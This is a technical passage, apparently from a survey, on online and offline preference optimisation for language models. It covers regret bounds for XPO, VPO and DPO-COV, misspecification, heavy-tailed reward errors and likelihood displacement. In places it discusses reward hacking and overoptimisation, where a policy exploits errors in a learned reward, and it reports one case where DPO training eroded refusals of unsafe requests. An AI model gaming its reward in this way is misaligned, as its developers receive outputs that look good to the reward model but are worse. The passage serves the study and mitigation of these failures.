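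XPO's theorem assumes that $\Pi$ contains the best policy for the penalised true reward, and that the implicit reward of every response lies between $-V$ and $V$. With a suitable $\eta$, and up to a constant factor, the resulting policy satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\max_\pi J_\beta(\pi)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;(V+R)\,e^{2R}\,\log T\,\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|\,T/\delta)}{T}},$$

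where $T$ is the number of rounds, each with one label, and $J_\beta$ is the true value minus the KL penalty. The comparison is with the best policy of all, even if the reference policy covers it poorly.

The theorem doesn't need the convex reward class that DPO+SFT requires. In the offline derivation, the developer maximises over policies and minimises over rewards, and swapping these two operations requires convexity. Reversing the sign turns both into minimisations. With $V(\pi,r)$ as the penalised value of a policy relative to the baseline and $\mathcal L(r)$ as the fit to the labels,

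$$\min_r\Big\{\mathcal L(r)-\eta\max_\pi V(\pi,r)\Big\}=\min_\pi\min_r\Big\{\mathcal L(r)-\eta V(\pi,r)\Big\},$$

and two minimisations always give the same result in either order. The training loss itself is still non-convex, even for log-linear policies, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as $\beta$ shrinks. Their theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum.

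The bound is also numerically weak. With $R=V=1$, $C_{\text{cov}}=2$, 1,000 candidate policies, $\delta=0.05$ and the constant set to 1, the bound is 8.4 after 10,000 labels and falls to 0.1 only after about half a billion. A real policy class would have a much larger coverability coefficient. If a policy could put all its probability on any one of a million answers to each prompt, the coefficient would be at least a million, because no distribution can give every answer a probability above one in a million.

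### Value-incentivised preference optimisation

Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), from Cen and colleagues, includes the best policy's value in the loss used to learn the reward, with opposite signs for offline and online training. Preference labels don't determine the overall level of the reward, so VPO sets the average reward of a chosen baseline policy to zero. The value then reduces to the same log-probability term as in XPO, computed on responses from the baseline. Online VPO differs from XPO mainly in drawing both responses in each pair from the current policy.

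The theorem for VPO is narrower. It assumes that rewards are linear in $d$ fixed features. If the weights have length at most $W$ and the baseline is the reference policy, the total regret over $T$ rounds grows at most in proportion to

$$e^{2W+W/\beta}\sqrt{dT},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Average regret per round therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, but with $W=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ the exponential factor is about 160,000. The bound for XPO has no such dependence on $1/\beta$.

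Optimism makes results somewhat worse at first. In a simulation with ten responses, VPO with a well-chosen bonus had slightly more total regret than plain maximum likelihood over the first 100 rounds, but less in the long run. On a summarisation task, VPO overtook online DPO later in training, but its win rate fluctuated more, and the fluctuations grew with the bonus.

### Three rounds with language models

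Xie et al. and Cen et al. tested their methods over three rounds, with a large batch of new pairs in each. Xie et al. started from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Cen et al. used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already had one round of offline DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model and method | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
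|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, online DPO | 9.08% | 23.27% | 23.68% | 27.33% |
| Llama, XPO | 9.08% | 22.14% | 24.65% | 29.35% |
| Mistral, online DPO | 15.41% | 20.53% | 22.12% | 22.19% |
| Mistral, VPO | 15.41% | 22.53% | 21.84% | 22.15% |

Both online DPO and the optimistic methods improve a great deal on the starting model, but the optimistic term makes little difference. XPO finishes 2 points ahead of online DPO, and Xie and colleagues warn that the win rate can vary by 3 to 4 points between random seeds. VPO finishes level with online DPO after one round instead of two. This might mean that it needs fewer labels, but Cen and colleagues took the DPO results from another paper.

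The evidence for XPO is somewhat better on school mathematics. Online DPO's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.8% after the first round to 72.9% after the third, while XPO's fell only from 76.6% to 76.0%. Xie and colleagues also compared XPO with an existing model whose developers had generated eight responses per prompt, four times as many as XPO, and kept the best and worst as a pair. That model beat XPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 with 31.7%, but scored 23.1% on Arena-Hard, where XPO scored 27.2%. Generating more candidates is a serious alternative to an optimism term when labels are cheap.

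The table can't show how much of the improvement comes from using fresh responses, because each round also adds prompts and labels. Isolating that effect would require an offline model trained on the same prompts with the same number of labels.

### Removing the exponential factor

XPO's bound still contains the exponential factor $e^{2R}$. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Mingyu Chen, Yiding Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that an online method can avoid this factor by choosing a better response to compare with each new one.

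XPO compares the current policy's response with one from the reference policy. As training progresses, the current policy wins almost every comparison, even when its response is far from the best available. If two candidate responses are 5 and 6 units better than the reference response, telling them apart by comparing each with the reference takes about 370 labels, as calculated earlier. Comparing them with a response as good as the weaker candidate takes only about five.

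The new method, SE-POPO, therefore divides training into several intervals, each with a different opponent. Within an interval, the opponent is a fixed policy that supplies the second response in every pair. The policy trained in that interval becomes the opponent for the next one.

The proof relies on an inequality that converts win rates into rewards. Let $y^*$ be the best response to a prompt, $y$ the current policy's response and $y'$ the opponent's. If $y$ is at most 1 unit better than $y'$, then

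$$r^*(x,y^*)-r^*(x,y)\;\le\;20R\,\big[P(y^*\succ y'\mid x)-P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

For a reward range of 10, the multiplier is 200, compared with about 22,000 in the general conversion. Each interval needs to improve on its opponent by only about one unit, so the number of intervals needed to cover the whole range is roughly proportional to $R$. Mingyu Chen and colleagues prove that the total number of labels grows polynomially with the reward range.

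SE-POPO also changes the exploration bonus. It favours rewards under which the policy would often beat its opponent, whereas XPO and VPO favour rewards under which the best policy has a high value. SE-POPO's bonus levels off once a win is almost certain, so the method gains little from assuming an extreme reward for an untested response. The change adds one line to DPO's code. Mingyu Chen and colleagues report better results than existing online methods with the same amount of data.

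Xie and colleagues don't sample both responses from the current policy because, at small $\beta$, doing so can stop the method from exploring, even if the reference policy has good coverage. Keeping the opponent fixed for a whole interval is a compromise between an opponent that never improves and one that changes with every update.

### Online DPO-COV

Chen and colleagues also give DPO-COV an online version. It collects pairs in the same way as XPO and keeps the noise terms and length penalty of offline DPO-COV. The loss after $t$ rounds is

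$$\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\Big[\ell_\lambda(m_i)+\eta\beta\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\Big],$$

where $\ell_\lambda$ is the capped loss, the margin $m_i$ includes the length term, and $\tilde y_i$ is the response from the reference policy. Setting $\lambda=1$ and $\omega=0$ gives XPO.

Theorem 2 in the paper bounds the regret of a policy picked at random from the $T$ trained ones, averaged over that choice. It assumes bounded rewards and a class that contains the true reward, but not convexity. With the prescribed $\eta$ and $\lambda\ge\sigma(R)$, the regret, including the charges for length and KL divergence, is with probability at least $1-\delta$ no more than

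$$37\,(3+e^R)\,\log T\,\sqrt{\frac{G_{\text{on}}}{T}\Big(\log\frac{4T\mathcal N}{\delta}+\|\xi^*\|_1\Big)}.$$

Here $\|\xi^*\|_1$ is the total noise in the labels and $\mathcal N$ is the covering number of the reward class. The coefficient $G_{\text{on}}$ resembles XPO's coverability, except that the covering distribution must itself be a policy in the class. In the two-policy example with verse, this requirement raises $G_{\text{on}}$ from 2 to 100, because neither policy covers the other well. Adding their mixture to the class would bring it back down to 2.

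Compared with XPO's theorem, this one tolerates some label noise and has a smaller exponential factor (151 instead of 22,000 for a reward range of 5). The condition on $\lambda$ again forces every noise estimate to zero, so the theorem doesn't show any benefit from the noise terms. For clean labels, a reward range of 1, $G_{\text{on}}=2$, 1,000 candidate rewards and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 140 after 7,000 labels and falls below the reward range only after about 1.3 billion. If a constant share of labels is wrong, total noise grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound rises with $\log T$ as the developer collects more labels.

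Outside the settings that the theorem allows, the noise terms can also hinder exploration. Labels that contradict the policy are needed to correct an overrated response, but the capped loss limits their effect because they might be corrupted.

#### The three-round experiment

Chen and colleagues ran three rounds with the same Gemma model and hyperparameters as their offline experiment. In each round, they mixed the new pairs with half of the Argilla data. The table shows the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 alongside the offline results on the original labels.

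| Method | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-COV | 7.61% | 7.87% |
| Noise terms only | 7.04% | 7.03% |
| DPO | 6.29% | 6.58% |
| Pessimism (offline) or optimism (online) only | 5.50% | 6.23% |
| Length penalty only | 7.30% | 6.19% |
| Starting model | 4.92% | 4.92% |

DPO-COV again ranks first, 1.3 points ahead of online DPO. That lead is about ten of the 805 questions, or roughly one standard error if the two win rates are independent. DPO-COV beats the version with only noise terms by about seven questions. The version with only optimism does slightly worse than plain online DPO, so the experiment provides no evidence that exploration helped. The paper reports one win rate per method, without error bars.

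Online training itself also had little effect. Plain DPO gained 0.3 points, or about two questions, while the length-only version lost 1.1. The theory doesn't predict that loss, so differences of a point between runs may be chance. The theorem also describes many rounds with one label each, whereas the experiment had three rounds, so the policy could learn from new labels and then collect more only twice.

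### Label costs and remaining errors

Each new label requires two generated responses and a judgement, and each round requires more training. Human labelling also takes time, so developers usually collect large batches and run few rounds. Some labels go to unfamiliar responses that turn out to be bad. If users provide the labels instead of paid annotators, the users see these bad responses.

These costs make automated labels attractive. Chen and colleagues used the same 8-billion-parameter preference model as Xie and colleagues. It is a language model trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Cen and colleagues also used language models as labellers, so none of these language-model experiments shows how well optimism works with fresh human labels.

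When a preference model supplies the labels, more rounds of training do not correct its errors. The regret bound applies to the reward implied by the preference model rather than the true reward, so even perfect online training produces a policy that favours responses the preference model overrates. Optimism may make this worse by leading the policy to try unusual responses, on which the preference model may be less reliable. To detect the problem, a developer needs some labels from a more trustworthy source, especially for responses from later rounds.

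The same applies to human labellers with a systematic bias. If they prefer padded answers, new comparisons will repeat the bias. In Cen and colleagues' experiment, the average length of VPO's answers rose from 1,638 characters after the first round to 1,713 after the third. The raw win rate rose by half a point, but the length-controlled win rate fell by 0.4 points. These changes are small, but they don't suggest that fresh labels reduce verbosity, and the optimism term does not depend on length.

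Xie and colleagues hope that exploration could eventually take models beyond human abilities, because checking a proof or program is often easier than writing one. But when labellers can't check answers reliably, they may reward convincing mistakes, and collecting more of their labels would reinforce those mistakes.

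## Testing the assumptions against a real training run

The theorems for offline and online methods share four assumptions: the model class contains the best policy or the true reward, a single reward explains the labels, rewards are bounded, and training finds the exact minimum of its loss. Some methods also need a convex reward class, a known source of responses or very few wrong labels. A developer can rarely check these conditions directly but can often detect the consequences when one of them fails.

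### A model that cannot represent the best policy

The derivation of DPO assumes that the probability of each response to each prompt can be adjusted separately. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others too. The best policy may then lie outside the model class, which would violate realisability.

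Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in that case. Given unlimited clean labels, it picks the implicit reward $r$ in the class that minimises

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big),$$

where $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the data compare the two responses, and the KL divergence measures the gap between the true and modelled preference rates. If the class contains the true reward, the minimum is zero whatever the counts. Otherwise DPO fits common pairs at the expense of rare ones, and the result depends on which comparisons the developer happened to collect.

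Their example has one prompt and three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single weight $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can't make both better responses more likely at once. We calculated the policies below for $\beta=1$.

| Policy | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
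| DPO, nearly all pairs compare rewards 2 and 1 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare rewards 2 and 3 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

In the second row, DPO makes the model worse, even though the labels are clean and the reference policy covers every response well. This failure requires some pairs to be more common than others. If the reference policy had generated both responses in each pair, all three pairs would be equally common and DPO would improve the model, though by less than half as much as RLHF.

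Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO as a remedy. It gives every response in the data its own adjustable number and adds the difference between a pair's two numbers to the pair's margin. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. A penalty discourages values that would change the direction in which the policy should move. With unlimited data and a large $\beta$, AuxDPO approximately recovers the RLHF solution. Real data sets contain far fewer responses than a model has weights, so completely ruling out values that change this direction would usually force all the numbers to zero and leave ordinary DPO. In practice, the method therefore depends on the strength of the penalty.

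After training on UltraFeedback, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam, compared with 27.1% for DPO and 25.4% before training. Misspecification may not explain all of this large gain, because the extra numbers enter the loss in the same place as R³M's noise terms and could also be compensating for wrong labels.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with two-stage RLHF when both have unlimited data and exact optimisation, measuring value after subtracting the KL penalty.

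| | Policy class contains the best policy | Policy class is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Reward class contains the true reward | Equal | RLHF at least as good |
| Reward class is too small | DPO at least as good | Either can win |

The policy class is more likely than the reward model class to be too small. A reward model only has to score a finished response, whereas a policy's probabilities at each token must reflect the rewards of all the continuations that the reference policy might produce. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO cannot always close the resulting gap, even with a specially designed sampling rule.

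Training a separate reward model can also require less data than DPO. In a two-token task where only $k$ of $d$ features affect part of the reward, the squared error of a reward model can shrink as $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks no faster than $d/n$. With 4,096 features, of which 5% matter, $k\log d$ is about 1,700, so the advantage is only a factor of 2.4, ignoring unknown constants. The estimator that achieves the faster rate requires a lot of computation.

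In experiments with GPT-2 Large, RLHF beat online DPO when Shi and colleagues weakened the policy by freezing half its layers. Online DPO won when they weakened the reward model instead. Both results match the theory, though GPT-2 Large has only 774 million parameters.

Theorists can add a term to their bounds for the distance between the model class and the truth, but nobody knows how large that term is for a language model. A developer can get indirect evidence by training a separate reward model on the same pairs and comparing its held-out accuracy with DPO's implicit reward. If the reward model is clearly more accurate, DPO has not captured some of the information in the labels.

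### Preferences that no single reward explains

A developer can test the Bradley-Terry model's predictions. If labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they should prefer A to C 88% of the time. Collecting all three comparisons for a few hundred sets of responses would show how far the labels depart from this pattern.

Pooled labels can fail the test even when every labeller is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of labellers then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting reward gives all three responses the same value and predicts an even split on every pair.

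Without a single reward, even good coverage of an unbeaten policy is not enough to find it, as Huang and colleagues proved. A small example shows why. The reference policy gives responses A and B half the time each and never gives C, and labellers are evenly split between A and B. There are two possibilities that fit these data:

- A beats C 75% of the time, and C always beats B. A is then unbeaten.
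- B beats C 75% of the time, and C always beats A. B is then unbeaten.

The data cover the unbeaten response well in both cases, but the developer cannot tell from the data which case is true. We calculate that any policy the developer chooses will lose to some response at least 58% of the time in one of the two cases. Neither case is possible under the Bradley-Terry model, because an even split between A and B means they have equal rewards and must do equally well against C.

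The unavoidable loss in Huang and colleagues' theorem means that, on average over data sets, some other policy beats the trained one at least 53% of the time. That margin is small, but more data of the same kind cannot remove it.

An iterative version of χPO offers a partial remedy. It learns a model of the preferences and then trains the policy against earlier versions of itself. Its guarantee requires the reference policy to cover a strong opponent for every candidate policy. In the example, the strong opponent is C, which the reference policy never produces. A developer who finds cyclic preferences therefore needs comparisons with a wider range of responses, as well as more comparisons of the good ones.

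### Rare responses with very large errors

The regret bounds assume that rewards lie in a fixed range. Without this assumption, the KL penalty can fail completely, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove. They write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and suppose that the error is heavy-tailed. This means that the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. The argument has four steps:

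1. Choose a high threshold $t$. Let $q$ be the small probability that the reference policy produces a response with an error above $t$.
2. Construct a policy that produces such responses with probability $c/t$, where $c$ is a fixed number, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy.
3. The average error rises by about $c$ or more, because a share $c/t$ of the responses now has an error above $t$.
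4. The KL divergence is roughly at most $(c/t)\log(1/q)$. For a heavy-tailed error, $\log(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence approaches zero as $t$ increases.

The learned reward can therefore rise by any amount while the KL divergence stays close to zero. The true reward barely changes if it has no heavy tail, because the policy differs from the reference policy on only a tiny share of responses. For example, let $q=t^{-3}$ and $c=10$. The divergence is 0.15 nats at $t=1{,}000$ and 0.0003 nats at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. If the tail were exponential, with $q=e^{-t}$, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

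A χ² penalty prevents this if the error has finite variance. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error can rise by at most $\sqrt{C(\pi)-1}$ times its standard deviation under the reference policy. In the example with $t=1{,}000$, the coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is about 100,000, which χPO would penalise heavily.

The scores from reward models in use may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for text with an unusually high score, but the best example they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so rarer and larger errors may exist.

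Light tails do not guarantee success either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty keeps raising the true reward if that reward is unbounded, both the reward and the error have light tails, and the two are independent. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true quality fall, likely because the errors depend on quality. If a reward model is right on average but makes larger errors on mediocre responses than on very good or very bad ones, selecting for high scores will mostly select overrated mediocre responses.

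Developers can limit large errors by clipping the learned reward to a fixed range, but this also removes real differences above the top of that range. They should at least plot the scores of a large sample of the policy's responses and read the highest-scoring ones.

### Training that makes preferred responses less likely

Regret bounds usually apply to the exact minimiser of a loss. Gradient descent may stop well short of that minimiser, and the policies it produces along the way can behave badly even as the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies likelihood displacement, in which preference training lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. This is harmless if the lost probability moves to equally good responses, but it can also move to responses with the opposite meaning.

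Researchers had previously attributed drops in the probability of preferred responses to long responses, conflicts between training examples or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues excluded the first two by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over ten runs, fell from 85% to as little as 1% during training. "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that became more likely.

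This happens because of how a model represents tokens. The model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of that token's vector and the hidden state, an internal vector that summarises the text so far. When each response is a single token, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels what their vectors have in common.

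Suppose token vectors have two coordinates, agreement and emphasis, and "No" is $(-1,0)$, "Never" is $(-1.5,1)$ and "Yes" is $(1,0)$. Training to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state along $(0.5,-1)$. Each unit of movement lowers the score of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 1.75, but raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, after five units "No" has fallen to 5% and "Yes" has risen to 95%. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO margin has risen from 0 to 0.625, so the loss has fallen as intended.

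For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's hidden states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. Pairs with high scores contribute most to displacement.

The effect can undo safety training. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this more effectively than adding an SFT term did.

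Finding the exact minimum of the DPO loss might not solve the problem, because no label covers "Yes" and the loss does not limit its probability. Theorists can reply that this is a coverage failure, which pessimistic methods address. The refusal experiment suggests that adding an SFT term only partly fixes it. A developer should therefore track the log-probability of preferred responses and, if it falls, read fresh samples to see what has replaced them.

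### Putting numbers into a bound

Even when every assumption holds, a bound may be too large to be informative. The leading term of the bound for χPO is

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

We assume a reward range of $R=1$, a comparison policy with $C=2$, and $n=60{,}000$ pairs, about the size of UltraFeedback. We also assume $V=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, and we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1. For neural networks, we count every possible setting of the 16-bit weights as a separate policy.

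| Policy class | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert$ | Leading term |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 million policies | 20 | 0.41 |
| Adapter with 40 million weights | 440 million | 1,800 |
| Model with 7 billion weights | 78 billion | 24,000 |

Regret can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bounds for the two networks are vacuous. Reducing the leading term to 0.1 for the full model would take about 3.4 quadrillion pairs. The figure in the first row is too low because it omits two terms of the full bound. With the best $\beta$, each is as large as the leading term, so the total is 1.2.

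Counting every setting of the weights overstates the size of the class, since fine-tuning starts from one model and may reach only a small part of it. But a sharper count would bring the leading term below 1 only if it reduced $\log|\Pi|$ to less than about 134, which is the information in twelve 16-bit weights.

### Whether loose bounds can still rank methods

Theorists can reply that a bound is useful even if its constants are not, because researchers can use it to identify which quantities matter, understand why a method fails and find a reason to prefer one method to another.

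Proving that one method is better than another requires both a smaller upper bound for the first and a proof that the second can do badly, because the second method's upper bound may be loose. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO can do badly with their four-response problem and its extension to every $\beta$, so the case for χPO over DPO is unusually complete. The comparison still concerns the worst case, which a particular data set may not resemble.

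Huang and colleagues' summarisation experiment supports this ranking, but only where overoptimisation is severe. In a two-epoch run, DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch and then declined, while χPO's kept rising and then levelled off. The theory also explains χPO's weak results on responses written by other models.

Ranking methods by their guarantees is less reliable for predicting ordinary benchmark results. In Rashidinejad and Tian's results, SimPO, which has no regret bound, beat χPO in three of four comparisons. CHES filtering also has no regret bound, yet it protected refusals better than the SFT term did. A guarantee is therefore a reason to expect fewer severe failures under the conditions of the proof, but it is weak evidence about which method will score highest in a well-tuned run.

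### A checklist for a training run

A developer can check five things that the theorems leave open:

- Record which model wrote each response and how the pairs were selected. χPO's guarantee depends on both.
- Estimate the label noise rate by having careful readers judge a random sample of pairs again. With 400 pairs and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. Check whether the errors cluster by labeller, topic or response length, because methods for random flips don't correct systematic errors.
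- Generate responses from the trained policy and compute the logarithm of their probability ratios to the reference policy. The average estimates the KL divergence, and its exponential is a lower limit on the coverage coefficient. Look at the largest ratios separately, since a few responses can dominate the coefficient.
- Ask people to compare several checkpoints with the SFT model on prompts outside the training data. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points.
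- Measure length at fixed quality. Among the comparisons that judges call a tie, check whether the trained model's answers are longer than the SFT model's. If they are, the extra text has not made the answers better in the judges' eyes. Include prompts that need long answers, so that the check also reveals a length penalty that is too strong.

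## Fixes that come without a guarantee

Before most of the theorems existed, developers tried to limit overoptimisation by training larger reward models, combining several of them, restricting how far the policy could move, or stopping training early. None of these methods has a regret bound, but some simple changes to the loss have matched or beaten provable methods in direct tests.

### Larger reward models and more data

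Gao and colleagues found that the constants $a$ and $b$ in their overoptimisation curves change smoothly as the reward model grows. A developer can therefore fit the curves with small reward models and predict roughly how a larger one will behave.

The benefit of a better reward model depends on how the developer optimises the policy. According to the fitted formulas, the highest true reward is $a^2/4b$ for best-of-$n$ sampling and $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. If $a/b$ is 3 and a better reward model lowers $b$ by a tenth, the peak rises by 11% for best-of-$n$ and by 26% for reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, the peak also moves from a KL divergence of 55 nats to 106, so the policy can train for longer before its quality falls.

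More preference data also help, but only slowly, as Aouad and colleagues showed. A larger reward model has a different drawback. Developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, so if no larger pretrained model is available, someone has to train one first.

### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble avoids that cost by fine-tuning the same pretrained model several times. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ that the reward models give a response:

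$$\text{mean: } \bar r=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i r_i,\qquad \text{uncertainty-weighted: } \bar r-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

Suppose four reward models score a response at 1 and the fifth scores it at 6. The mean is 2, the worst case is 1, and the uncertainty-weighted score with $\lambda=0.5$ is 0. If all five score another response at 1.5, that response ranks below the first under the mean but above it under the other two rules, which are informal versions of pessimism. The uncertainty-weighted rule also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the developer has to choose $\lambda$ again.

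#### The experiment with noisy labels

Coste and colleagues used the same design as Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplying the "true" reward. They trained smaller reward models on responses to 46,000 prompts, either with clean labels or with 25% of the labels reversed, and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble contained five reward models that were trained on identical data and differed only in the order of the data and the random starting weights of the final layer.

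For best-of-$n$ sampling, the researchers drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 30% on clean labels and 75% on noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation, but taking the mean of the ensemble's rewards led to it when labels were noisy.

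These percentages compare the ensembles with single reward models at the end of optimisation. A single model that overoptimises has passed its best point by then, so the gain over one stopped at its peak would be smaller. The test is also far more demanding than ordinary use. Generating and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 processors, or 42 minutes per prompt.

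In PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the final reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which clearly reduced performance. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before the policy's quality suffered.

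The improvement remained when Coste and colleagues used more data or larger reward models, including ones with 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the policy. At that size, an ensemble takes substantial compute, since five reward models have 6.5 billion parameters in total.

#### Errors that all members share

Ensembles detect errors on which their members disagree. If all five reward models overrate a response by the same amount, the variance is zero and no rule lowers the inflated score. Length bias is likely to inflate scores in this way when all the models learn from the same labels.

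Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding models to an ensemble. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the typical error by 23%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 29%. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

The lowest score from five reward models can still be too high, even if the models' errors are independent. If each model has a 50% chance of overrating a response, all five will overrate it about 3% of the time, or about 390 times in 12,500 responses. The lowest score usually overrates these responses by less than a single model would, but searching for a high score still favours them.

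PEPO, the method of Barla and colleagues, applies the worst-case idea to DPO policies and has a proof that relies on training each ensemble member on a separate part of the data. Coste and colleagues instead trained every member on all the data, because reward models trained on less data are less accurate. Their members therefore share every wrong label, and no theorem shows that the members' lowest score is a safe estimate.

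#### Averaging the weights

Scoring each response with several networks is slow, so Ramé and colleagues proposed averaging the weights of several fine-tuned reward models to produce one network. The developer still has to train every model, but uses only the averaged network to score responses.

If the reward is linear and model $i$ gives a response with features $\phi$ the score $w_i^\top\phi$, the weight-averaged model gives it $\bar w^\top\phi$, which is exactly the mean of the original scores. Weight averaging therefore smooths out individual errors but does not penalise responses on which the models disagree. In the example above, it would still favour the response with four scores of 1 and one of 6. The equality is only approximate for deep networks, so the poor result for the mean under noisy labels suggests that weight averaging may also do poorly, but does not test it directly.

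### Limits on the policy and its reward

A developer can also limit the optimisation itself. A KL budget sets the largest permitted divergence from the reference policy, $B$, instead of a fixed penalty:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le B.$$

Using this budget is equivalent, at the optimum, to using the usual objective with a suitable $\beta$. The training program can raise $\beta$ when the policy exceeds the budget and lower it when the policy is under it. The budget has the practical advantage of not depending on the scale of the rewards. With a fixed $\beta$, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

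A budget limits the damage from a mistaken reward but does not identify the mistake. In the earlier example, the reference policy answers in verse 1% of the time and the reward model overrates verse. A budget of 0.1 nats lets the share of verse rise to about 8%, and a budget of 1 nat to 36%. The same limits would apply if verse really were better.

Another option is to constrain the learned reward, as Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) do to counter overoptimisation. In the simplest form, the policy gains nothing from raising its average learned reward above a cap. If verse is overrated by 0.5 and the cap allows an average gain of 0.1, the share of verse stops rising at 21%. The cap is hard to choose because the developer has to measure true quality in a trial run to find the learned reward at which quality starts to fall, and that point may change with the reward model or the prompts.

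### How DPO-type methods decline

DPO has no separate reward model to enlarge or average, so developers mostly rely on $\beta$, early stopping and the choice of loss. In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested these choices by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summarisation data, using seven values of $\beta$ and three losses. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the data.

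Each loss is a function of the implicit-reward margin $m$. DPO uses $-\log\sigma(m)$, IPO uses $(m-1)^2$, and SLiC uses $\max(0,\,1-m)$. The table shows how strongly one pair pushes its margin up.

| Loss | Margin 0 | Margin 0.5 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| IPO | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| SLiC | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between preferred and rejected responses grows, the SLiC loss stops falling at a margin of 1, and the IPO loss penalises margins above its target. Training with any of the three led to overoptimisation, so stopping at a fixed margin was not enough to prevent it. DPO and SLiC behaved alike, while IPO kept divergence from the reference model lower and its performance declined less. The penalty on margins above the target may explain IPO's advantage.

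Model size mattered too. With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference policy and started to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest model showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO.

#### Why the loss leaves room for bad responses

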